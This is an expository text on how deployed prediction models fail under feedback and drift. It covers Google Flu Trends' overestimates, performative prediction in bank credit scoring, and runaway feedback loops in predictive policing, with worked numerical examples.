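In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC traced much of the error to the model's choice of search terms. Searches for complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and for their symptoms, made up 48% of the model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the earlier relationship between searches and doctor visits implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC's figures.

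Google released a revised model in September 2009. It used about 160 search terms instead of about 40, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, up from 8%. For the spring wave, the revised model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the original. But Google had trained the revised model on data from that wave, so the autumn wave was a better test. The new estimates tracked the autumn wave's rise and fall closely, although they understated the total excess illness by about a quarter.

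Google then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani, *Science*, March 2014). The worst overestimate came in the week of 13 January 2013. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues), Google's own account of the failure, gives Google's estimate for that week as 10.56% and the CDC figure as 4.52%.

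Google's engineers treated 2012–13 as an isolated bad season. A year earlier, in the first week of 2012, their estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's figure was 1.74%, a gap of only about 1.1 percentage points. A follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), measured the errors as proportions, and by that standard Google's estimate was already about 65% too high.

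A much simpler method would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Over the period that *The Parable of Google Flu* tested, Google's average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a projection from earlier CDC reports and the time of year.

### Winter terms, news coverage and a changed search page

With 50 million candidates and 1,152 data points, some queries were likely to match the flu curve only because they also peaked in winter. *The Parable of Google Flu* describes the original model as "part flu detector, part winter detector". Basketball queries matched in this way, though none got into the final 45. Searches about pneumonia and bronchitis are a more plausible source of error, because both illnesses have other causes that are common in winter. This explanation fits the failure to detect an outbreak in spring, but it does not explain why a revised model,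 with far fewer searches about complications, produced estimates that were too high two years later.

Google blamed news coverage for the 2012–13 error. According to Copeland and colleagues, alarming reports led people to search for flu when they didn't have it. Google already had "spike detectors" that removed sudden jumps in searches, but had designed them for news stories whose effect lasted three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searches continued all season.

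The main evidence that news coverage caused Google's error is a chart in which the two rise together. Lazer and colleagues object that the chart appears to include news data only from 2010 onwards, and that heavy coverage in 2012–13 cannot explain the large proportional errors of the previous winter. They add that the 2009 model performed relatively well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic. This last objection is less persuasive because Google had fitted that model to data from 2003 to September 2009, which favoured search terms that tracked flu well during the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. News coverage probably contributed to the 2012–13 error, but it does not explain the errors over the whole two years well.

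Lazer and his co-authors suspected that changes to Google's search page had contributed to the overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed a general query about flu might then search for a treatment, and Flu Trends might count both searches. The timing fits, since the run of overestimates began in August 2011. *The Parable of Google Flu* also reports that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Google's errors.

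This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because nobody outside Google knew which terms the model counted. In the Guardian article *Google Flu Trends is no longer good at predicting flu, scientists find*, Lazer himself said of this explanation that "we don't know that for sure".

Google changed the search page itself, while the spring outbreak and the news coverage were outside changes. Google usually bases its suggestions on what other people have searched for, so popular queries attract more searches, creating a feedback loop inside the search engine. This is not performative prediction, because Google changed the page to improve its search business and there is no sign that the flu estimates influenced the decision.

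### When the inputs change and when their meaning changes

Fybish and Susnjak's distinction between a change in the mix of cases and a change in what the features mean corresponds to the two factors in the distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ alone. Concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of doctor visits have always been for flu-like illness when one search per 1,000 was about flu, and 6% when three were. The model therefore estimates the percentage of visits by doubling the number of flu searches per 1,000. Each winter in this example lasts ten weeks.

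| Winter | Weeks with 1 flu search per 1,000 | Weeks with 3 per 1,000 | Average estimate | Average true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 4 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Severe | 3 | 7 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Mild, after the search page starts suggesting flu queries | 6 | 4 | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The severe winter is a case of covariate shift. There are more flu searches than usual, but each level of searching corresponds to the same amount of illness as before, so the estimates are right. In the mild winter, the suggestions have doubled the number of searches for a given amount of illness, so every estimate is twice the true figure.

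Many teams monitor a deployed model by comparing its recent inputs with its training inputs, because this does not require waiting for outcomes. Here, such a monitor would raise a false alarm in the severe winter. It would report nothing in the mild winter, because the search volumes are identical to those of an ordinary year.

Google's spike detectors were input monitors too. A better version might have flagged the long rise in searches in 2012–13, but no one could tell from search counts alone whether flu or news had caused it. Google later reduced the effect of searches when news coverage was heavy. Lazer and colleagues warn that this could hide a real epidemic, since severe flu also makes news.

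Comparing estimates with outcomes can reveal concept drift if the measure is suitable. Correlation alone may not reveal it because, like AUC, it stays the same if every estimate doubles. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates correlated closely with the CDC's figures in 2012–13 ($R^2 = 0.90$), but rose by 1.91 percentage points for each additional point in the CDC's figure. This slope should have been close to 1, so the difference is direct evidence that a given volume of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of illness.

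### Whether publishing the terms would have helped

Google kept its list of search terms secret because it feared that publicity would distort the searches. When the service launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of the queries the model used, and Copeland and colleagues recall that searches for it rose immediately. The readers who searched for it had no wish to change the flu estimate, so this was feedback rather than gaming. *The Parable of Google Flu* found no sign that anyone had tried to manipulate the system.

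Google could have published the old search terms after replacing them in 2009, but even that carried some risk. The old and new models shared only 11 queries, though Cook and colleagues report that these made up half of the new model's search volume.

The list of search terms would probably have helped outsiders before the pandemic. An epidemiologist who saw how much the model depended on searches about pneumonia and bronchitis might have asked how it would perform in an outbreak that caused fewer complications or began in spring. With it, researchers could also have checked after 2011 whether the suggested searches were among the model's terms. Olson and colleagues say that secrecy made it hard to identify the causes of the errors.

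Google published its estimates and the CDC published its counts, so anyone could have seen in 2011 that Google's estimates were too high week after week. The model was also simple, with one input and two coefficients, and Google's engineers could read all of it. Reading the search terms could suggest what might go wrong, but finding out whether it had gone wrong required comparing the estimates with the official counts. Google still left the 2009 version running until August 2013.

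### Correcting the estimates with recent official counts

Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs to match recent outcomes. It suited Flu Trends because the errors persisted, so an overestimate one week usually meant another the next.

Google's own figures allow a rough trial. Two weeks before its worst estimate, Flu Trends gave 8.62% and the CDC's figure was 4.65%, so Google was too high by a factor of 1.85. Dividing the later estimate by that factor gives

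$$\frac{10.56\%}{1.85} \approx 5.7\%,$$

compared with the CDC's 4.52%. The error falls from 6.0 percentage points to 1.2, and nobody needs to know a single search term or decide whether news coverage or the search page was to blame.

More careful versions also work. In the Science paper, combining Google's current estimate with older CDC counts, Google's recent errors and the time of year reduced the average error from 0.486 points to 0.232, compared with 0.311 for the method without Google's data. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Flu Trends to a constantly refitted model of past flu levels reduced its average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. The searches still contained useful information, even though Google's fixed formula turned them into inaccurate estimates. Santillana (2014) proposed also reselecting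 the queries each week as new CDC data arrived.

Retraining before the season was much less effective. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the existing model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell only from 10.56% to 8.21%. Google has given conflicting accounts of how often it had retrained the model before then. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, says once a year, but according to the 2013 account, Google had not updated the model annually because the 2009 version was performing well.

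For the 2014–15 season, Google adopted a model that used CDC data as the season progressed. But *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found that the new model's errors were similar to those of some earlier seasons, so adding CDC data does not guarantee a better model. Google closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason, and later gave researchers access to search data to build their own models.

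Kandula and Shaman think the service's poor reputation is partly undeserved. Critics had compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, but officials had to act on preliminary ones, which the CDC revised as late reports arrived. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures, although its estimates were available at least a week earlier. A correction using only the data available at the time reduced Google's squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures.

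Recalibration cannot correct for a sudden change until the first official counts arrive, and those early weeks matter most in a pandemic. It is also impossible in countries without flu surveillance, where estimates from searches would be most valuable. Even where official counts exist, their relationship to actual flu levels can change. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, people went to the doctor with milder symptoms than usual. A model recalibrated on those visits would wrongly treat this change in habits as a change in flu levels.

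The correction also depends on outcomes that the model has not influenced. Flu Trends probably had little effect on how many people saw a doctor, so recent counts of those visits were a more reliable check on its estimates than recent hospital records are on a model whose alerts change patients' care.

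## A lender that retrains on the effects of its own model

A bank that retrains its credit model can check it only against whether customers repaid at the interest rates they were charged, and the bank set those rates with an earlier version of the model. It has no data as independent as the CDC's counts of doctor visits. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) founded the mathematical theory of such cases. It begins with a bank whose high interest rates for risky customers cause some of the defaults it predicts.

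In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) distinguish two effects of the bank's model that the theory describes in the same way. One is that the interest rate affects a customer's risk. This might be manageable if the model forecast each customer's risk at a stated rate, much as a doctor needs to know a patient's risk under a stated treatment. The other is that applicants change their finances to get a better score, which they consider harder to deal with.

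### The distribution map

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that records come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the bank starts using a model with parameters $\theta$. A strict model and a lenient one lead to different customers, interest rates and defaults.

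A model's performative risk is its average loss on the records that its own use produces. ("Risk" is the statistical term for average loss here, and does not mean the risk of default.)

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

$Z$ is a record of a customer's features and outcome. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the records used to test them.

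A model is performatively stable if the bank can deploy it, collect new records, retrain, and get the same parameters back:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

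A model is stable if no other model does better on the records it produced, so the bank can check for stability by retraining once on those records. To check for optimality, the bank would have to compare each model on the records that model itself would produce, and it has never seen those records for the other models. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data there never contradict the model even if a better one exists.

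### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which also works as a small loan example. Let $X = +1$ for applicants in a riskier group and $X = -1$ for those in a safer group, and let $Y = 1$ mean default. The model has a single parameter and predicts default with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

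Here $\mu$ is the part of the difference between the groups that does not depend on the bank's actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. The example sets both to 0.2 and uses squared error as the loss. These values produce far more defaults than a real bank would accept but keep the arithmetic simple.

Before the bank uses any model, it charges everyone the same rate ($\theta = 0$), and 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. Ordinary learning from these records gives $\theta = 0.20$. Once the bank uses this model, the riskier group pays more and 74% of its members default, so the next round of training gives $\theta = 0.24$. The round after that gives 0.248, and retraining settles at

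$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.25.$$

To find the optimum, write out the average loss of each model on its own records and minimise it:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2, \qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon} \approx 0.333.$$

| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual default rate, riskier group | Loss |
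|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss, but its predicted default rates are less accurate than the stable model's. It predicts a rate of 0.833 for the riskier group, but the actual rate is 0.767, and it understates the safer group's rate by the same amount. For an outcome with probability $p$ and a prediction $f$, the average squared error is $p(1-p) + (p-f)^2$. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is and is largest when $p$ is one half. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the optimal model adds 0.0044 to the loss through wrong probabilities, but it removes 0.0086 by pushing both groups' default rates away from one half, which makes defaults easier to predict.

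If the two groups are the same size, half of all applicants default under every model in the table. The optimal model only moves defaults from the safer group to the riskier one, so a bank that uses it gets a lower loss but not fewer bad loans.

A bank that monitored only its model's loss would also see an improvement from the start. The first model's loss was 0.21 on the old records, and it falls to 0.194 after deployment because the higher interest rates have made defaults in the riskier group easier to predict.

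### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that there are two ways to be good at prediction. Learning means fitting current conditions more closely. Steering means changing conditions so that they are easier to predict. If a model with parameters $\phi$ produced the current records, the performative risk of a new model $\theta$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

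$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ is the new model's average loss on records collected under the old model. Suppose the bank in the coin example has settled on the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. On the bank's current records, the optimal model looks worse, with a loss of 0.1944 compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. But if the bank deployed the optimal model, the change in people's behaviour would lower its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

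Ordinary retraining minimises only the learning term, so it would never select the optimal model from those records. Retraining still affects people, since the stable model also raises the riskier group's default rate, from 70% to 75%. But the algorithm doesn't choose parameters in order to produce that effect, whereas a bank that minimised performative risk would.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if three conditions hold. The distribution map must not be too sensitive. They measure sensitivity with the earth mover's distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance by which records would have to move to turn one distribution into another. A map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

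$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert,$$

so a small change to the model can cause only a small change in the population. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in a record. Finally, the loss must be strongly convex, which means that in every direction it curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola $\gamma\theta^2/2$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, then after $k$ rounds of retraining

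$$\lVert\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert.$$

Strong convexity keeps the best-fitting parameters from moving far when the data change a little, and low sensitivity keeps the data from changing much when the parameters move. Together, they make the changes shrink with each round of retraining. In the coin example, every round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point.

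Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail when any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining jumps between predictions of 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. A navigation app could face something similar if drivers crowd onto a road and jam it when the app predicts a low chance of congestion, but avoid the road and leave it clear when the app predicts a high chance. In another of their examples, the loss is a straight line rather than a curve, and retraining swings between the two extreme parameter values however weak the feedback is.

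*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a different kind of algorithm, which makes randomised predictions, can match outcomes on average even if the population's response jumps in this way. On the congested road, an app that predicted 0.49 on half the days and 0.51 on the others would be right on average, because the road would jam half the time, but it would be no use to a driver.

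When the feedback is too strong, a penalty on large predictions can sometimes restore convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome has a component that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, plus an effect proportional to the prediction. With a penalty of $\delta\theta^2$, the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\theta_t}{1+\delta},$$

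which converges whenever $|\varepsilon| < 1 + \delta$. Suppose visitors would watch a video for one extra hour because of its quality ($\mu = 1$), and that every extra hour the platform predicts leads it to promote the video enough to add 1.5 hours ($\varepsilon = 1.5$). Without a penalty the predictions run 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. With $\delta = 1$ they settle at 2. The actual figure is then 4, so the penalised model ranks videos by quality but predicts only half of the extra viewing. The ranking may also go wrong if promotion affects some videos more than others.

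### The distance between the stable and optimal models

If feedback is weak, a stable model is also nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{PO}} - \theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the greatest rate at which the loss can change as a record changes. For the coin, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the bound works out at 0.4. The true distance is 0.083, so the bound is correct but loose.

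The result matters because the optimum can be hard to find directly. The performative risk may curve downward even when the loss is strongly convex, so a search that follows the slope can end up at the wrong model. A bank with weak feedback can retrain instead, if it only wants low loss.

### A simulation with real credit records

Perdomo and colleagues tested these results on 18,357 people from a credit-scoring dataset published by Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. About 45% of them had defaulted. The data are real, but the response to the model is simulated. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Each applicant shifted these features by $-\varepsilon\theta$ to lower the predicted risk, where a larger $\varepsilon$ means that features are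 easier to change. The bank used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. In a second version with only two features, both changeable, retraining settled close to the performative optimum at low sensitivity and oscillated at high sensitivity.

The theorem covers only very weak responses in this setting. Given the penalty and smoothness that Perdomo and colleagues report, the guarantee applies only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.027. A feature with a weight of 1 would then shift by less than 3% of its standard deviation. Retraining can still work when $\varepsilon$ is well above that limit. When they took one small optimisation step per round instead of retraining fully, the process still converged for small $\varepsilon$, although none of the values they tried met the theoretical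 condition. They also examined $\varepsilon = 80$, where a weight of 0.1 would move everyone by eight standard deviations.

The simulation doesn't show how real borrowers respond, because the researchers wrote the rule for the response. It also doesn't test the interest-rate effect that the paper opens with, because applicants change their features but whether they default stays as it was in the original records. The experiment is about gaming, and it gives only indirect evidence about a bank that causes defaults.

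### Performative power

A firm can steer people only if its predictions affect them. Performative power measures the largest average change that a firm could cause among its users or customers:

$$P = \sup_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{a}\big)$$

There are $n$ people, and $a$ ranges over the actions open to the firm, such as possible changes to its algorithm. For person $i$, $z_i$ is that person's data now and $z_i^{a}$ is what the data would be if the firm took action $a$. The investigator chooses $d$, the measure of distance between the two. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, under suitable conditions, performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering:

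$$\text{PR}(\theta^*) - \text{PR}(\theta_{\text{PO}}) \le \xi P$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best model for current data and $\xi$ is a constant that depends on the loss. A firm with no performative power can only learn from current data.

In one economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. Similarly, a bank can't cause many defaults by charging too much if its customers can get the same loan more cheaply elsewhere. But if every bank bought its scores from the same company, borrowers would get the same prediction wherever they applied, and competition between banks would do little to protect them.

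Unlike most quantities in the theory, performative power can be estimated with ordinary experiments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment with Google search, in which consistently moving the top result down reduced clicks on it by as much as 66%. They then imagine a shopping-comparison site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. Assuming an effect one-fifth smaller than the measured one, to allow for the time spent in second place, Google could influence

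$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66 \approx 30\%$$

of the site's search traffic. This is a lower bound, because Google might have more effective actions available. The measure gives the size of a firm's influence and leaves open whether people are better or worse off for it.

### Maps that nobody has observed

The most practical objection to the theory is that banks don't know their distribution maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records one. To build such a dataset, a bank would have to deploy many models, wait years to see who defaulted under each, and accept the harm caused by the bad ones. Researchers therefore rely on simulated responses.

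Retraining requires no knowledge of the map because it uses only the records from the latest model. Searching for the optimum requires more information. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to reduce the number of models a bank has to try. After deploying one model, the bank can compute any other model's loss on the same records. If it also knows an upper limit on the map's sensitivity, it can calculate how much that loss could change if it deployed the other model, and so reject some models without deploying them. But the bank would have to learn this limit somehow, since it is itself a fact about the map.

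The original theory also assumes that the population depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same population. But borrowers may take years to work out how a new model treats them, and someone who defaulted under the last model may still be in debt under the next. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj that replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes both the current model and the previous population as inputs. Retraining still converges if the responses are weak enough.

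Later work relaxes the assumption further. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the population depend on every model deployed so far. It looks for a stable sequence of models, one where no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the records the sequence produced. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow the map itself to change over time, which is closer to the situation of a bank whose customers respond to its rates during a recession. In such settings retraining may never settle on one model. Hardt proves that if the feedback is weak enough, the influence of the starting model still fades, and that if conditions repeat in a regular cycle, the models eventually repeat too.

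These extensions address the objection about memory fairly well mathematically, but they strengthen the objection about ignorance, because a transition map is harder to observe than a distribution map.

### Low loss and people's welfare

Social scientists had earlier asked whether a public forecast can come true if people react to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions would invalidate economic forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true despite people's reactions, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. The concept of a stable point in machine learning comes from this result, which does not establish whether the outcome is good.

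In an example with invented figures, a bank's applicants are all alike, and it gives them all the same forecast and interest rate. If it forecasts that 10% will default, it charges a low rate and 10% default. If it forecasts 50% or 90%, it charges the corresponding higher rate, and 50% or 90% default. All three forecasts are correct and stable, so a bank that starts at 50% will stay there when it retrains. The average squared errors are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so by that measure the 50% forecast is the worst and the 90% forecast is as good as the 10% one.

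Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can match outcomes in every group that anyone checks and still explain none of the variation between people, while having the highest performative risk of any model under consideration. The 50% forecast is a simple case. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which studies AI forecasters, warns that the usual ways of scoring them reward more extreme outcomes, and observes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". It proposes scoring several forecasters against one another in a zero-sum contest, so that none gains by making the world more predictable if that helps all of them equally.

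Predictions meant to prevent an outcome have the opposite problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss schools that predict which students won't graduate and then help those at high risk. The coin example describes such a school if $Y = 1$ means dropping out and the feedback is negative, say $\varepsilon = -0.2$. The stable model then correctly predicts that 66.7% of the riskier students will drop out. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts only 64.3%, so these students get less help and 67.1% drop out. It understates their chance of dropping out because more help would bring that chance closer to 50%, which would make their outcomes harder to predict.

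One reply is that the fault lies in the choice of loss, because the theory works for any loss. Perdomo points out that a designer can replace squared error with a loss that rewards a desired outcome, such as $\ell = -y$, where $y = 1$ means graduating. Minimising performative risk then means deliberately steering students towards graduation. This is a good answer for a school, whose goal is easy to state and widely shared. It is less convincing for a bank, because borrowers and shareholders want different things. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss research by Liu and others that counts the harm a default does to the borrower as well as the lender's lost profit. The research found that common fairness rules for lending don't always help a disadvantaged group in the long run, compared with lending under no such rule.

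Fybish and Susnjak consider mistakes in credit scoring and bail decisions too serious to leave to automatic algorithms, however weak the feedback is. They advise against black-box retraining in these cases and recommend that people redesign the model to avoid social harm. This advice fits the arithmetic above, since retraining can converge and still settle at a stable point that is bad for borrowers.

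### Reading the map from the parameters

The bank's model in the coin example is about as transparent as a model can be, with one parameter that anyone can read. After retraining has settled, that parameter is 0.25. But $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ is 0.25 both when $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where the bank's own prices cause some of the defaults, and when $\mu = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, where they cause none. The default records don't distinguish the two cases either, because the riskier group defaults at a rate of 75% in both, exactly as the model predicts. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw such data might conclude that the model has no influence and is simply very good.

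*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a more general version of this result. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, its records cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features without further assumptions. Every applicant with a certain history got the same score, so the lender cannot see what would have happened to such applicants with a different score.

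A history of several models contains more information. If the bank kept its first three parameters, 0, 0.20 and 0.24, an analyst could compare the two steps:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.24 - 0.20}{0.20 - 0} = 0.2$$

Hardt proves that this calculation can recover both the strength of the feedback and the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model from three successive models. It assumes that the feedback is proportional to the prediction and that nothing else changes between rounds. If there had been no feedback and a recession had raised $\mu$ from 0.20 to 0.24, the bank would have obtained the same three parameters, and the analyst would mistake a changing environment for a feedback loop.

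Inspecting the model's weights reveals more about gaming than about the interest-rate effect. In the credit simulation, each applicant moves in the direction $-\theta$, so the weights show which features people will change and in which direction. They don't contain $\varepsilon$, which depends on how hard those changes are to make. For the interest-rate effect, the weights don't even show the direction, because it depends on how the bank sets interest rates from scores and how much debt its customers can bear.

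To learn how strong the feedback is, the bank needs to compare people with similar features who received different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that random variation in the predictions would make this possible, but regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. If customers with a predicted risk above 20% pay a higher rate, the bank can instead compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. Without further assumptions, this measures the effect of the higher rate only near the cut-off. A highly complex model can also help if its predictions vary in ways that the direct relation between features and outcomes does not.

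In experiments with American census data and simulated feedback, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues trained a second model that used the first model's predictions as an extra feature. The second model stayed accurate after they replaced the first, provided one of these sources of variation was present. When none was, adding the predictions made the second model less accurate on the new data. The method also requires the bank to have stored its prediction for each customer. Vaid similarly urged hospitals to record which patients a prediction had affected.

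## Police patrol forecasts that record their own patrols

A police department knows only about the crimes that somebody reported or an officer came across, whereas a lender eventually learns whether each of its borrowers repaid. If the department uses a forecast to decide where to send officers, the forecast also influences which crimes enter the records, even when it has no effect on the amount of crime.

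Place-based crime forecasting uses past incidents to predict which small areas of a city will have the most crime next. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, adapted its method from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The program divides the city into grid cells and estimates the rate of crime in cell $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}.$$

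Here $\mu_n$ is the cell's baseline rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier incidents there. Each incident raises the predicted rate by $\theta\omega$, and the increase then decays exponentially at rate $\omega$. With $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, for example, a burglary adds 0.02 expected burglaries per day at first and about half as much a week later. Officers patrol the cells with the highest predicted rates and log what they find, and the program uses these new records in its next forecast.

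The model is trained to fit its predicted rates closely to recorded incidents, but the police want to reduce crime, so they need to know where it happens. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides the records into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers observe. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where officers were, and they are a minority of all records. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80% of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6%. The share discovered by officers is presumably much higher for offences such as drug possession, which have no victim to call the police.

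### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. Each colour's share of the urn is therefore both the crime forecast for its district and the chance that the officer is sent there. The department aims to patrol each district in proportion to its share of the crime.

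Suppose first that the districts have equal crime rates but unequal records, with 600 past crimes in A and 400 in B, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in A. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and so finds, on average, 60% of the new crimes there. The forecast therefore has no tendency to move towards the correct figure of 50%. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. With counts of 600 and 400, the draw has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so the old imbalance almost certainly persists. With counts of six and four, the standard deviation is about 15 points, and luck in the early days largely determines the result.

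Now suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and that the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. If B's share of the balls is $x$, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

$$\frac{0.11\,x}{0.11\,x + 0.10\,(1-x)}.$$

At $x = 50\%$ this chance is 52.4%, B's true share of the crime. But those additions raise $x$, which raises the chance to 54.8% at $x = 52.4\%$ and 90.8% at $x = 90\%$. The chance exceeds $x$ everywhere between 0 and 100%, so the process can settle only when every patrol goes to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1.

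The urn can take an extremely long time to approach the limit that the theorem describes. If it starts with ten balls of each colour and luck plays no part, B's share reaches two-thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes, which would take some 800 years at one visit a day. Over any realistic period, early luck matters more than the small difference in crime. The process moves faster if the department discards old records, because each new crime then has a larger effect on the proportions. In simulations with Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day, and within 1,000 days practically all patrols were going to the district with the most crime.

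Whether this is a failure depends on what the department wants. An officer who always went to B would discover a crime on 11% of days, slightly more than the 10.5% under a proportional plan. But the records would show no crime in A, and no patrol would notice if crime there increased.

### Adding reports from the public

Reported incidents reach the department from both districts wherever the officer is, which limits the runaway effect. The table gives the long-run share of patrols that the urn model assigns to the district with more crime. The first row is the example above, and the other two use drug-crime rates that Ensign and colleagues took from the Oakland data. The mixed column gives equal weight to reported and discovered incidents.

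| Districts | True share of crime | Discovered incidents only | Discovered and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two most-recorded districts | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's most-recorded district and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

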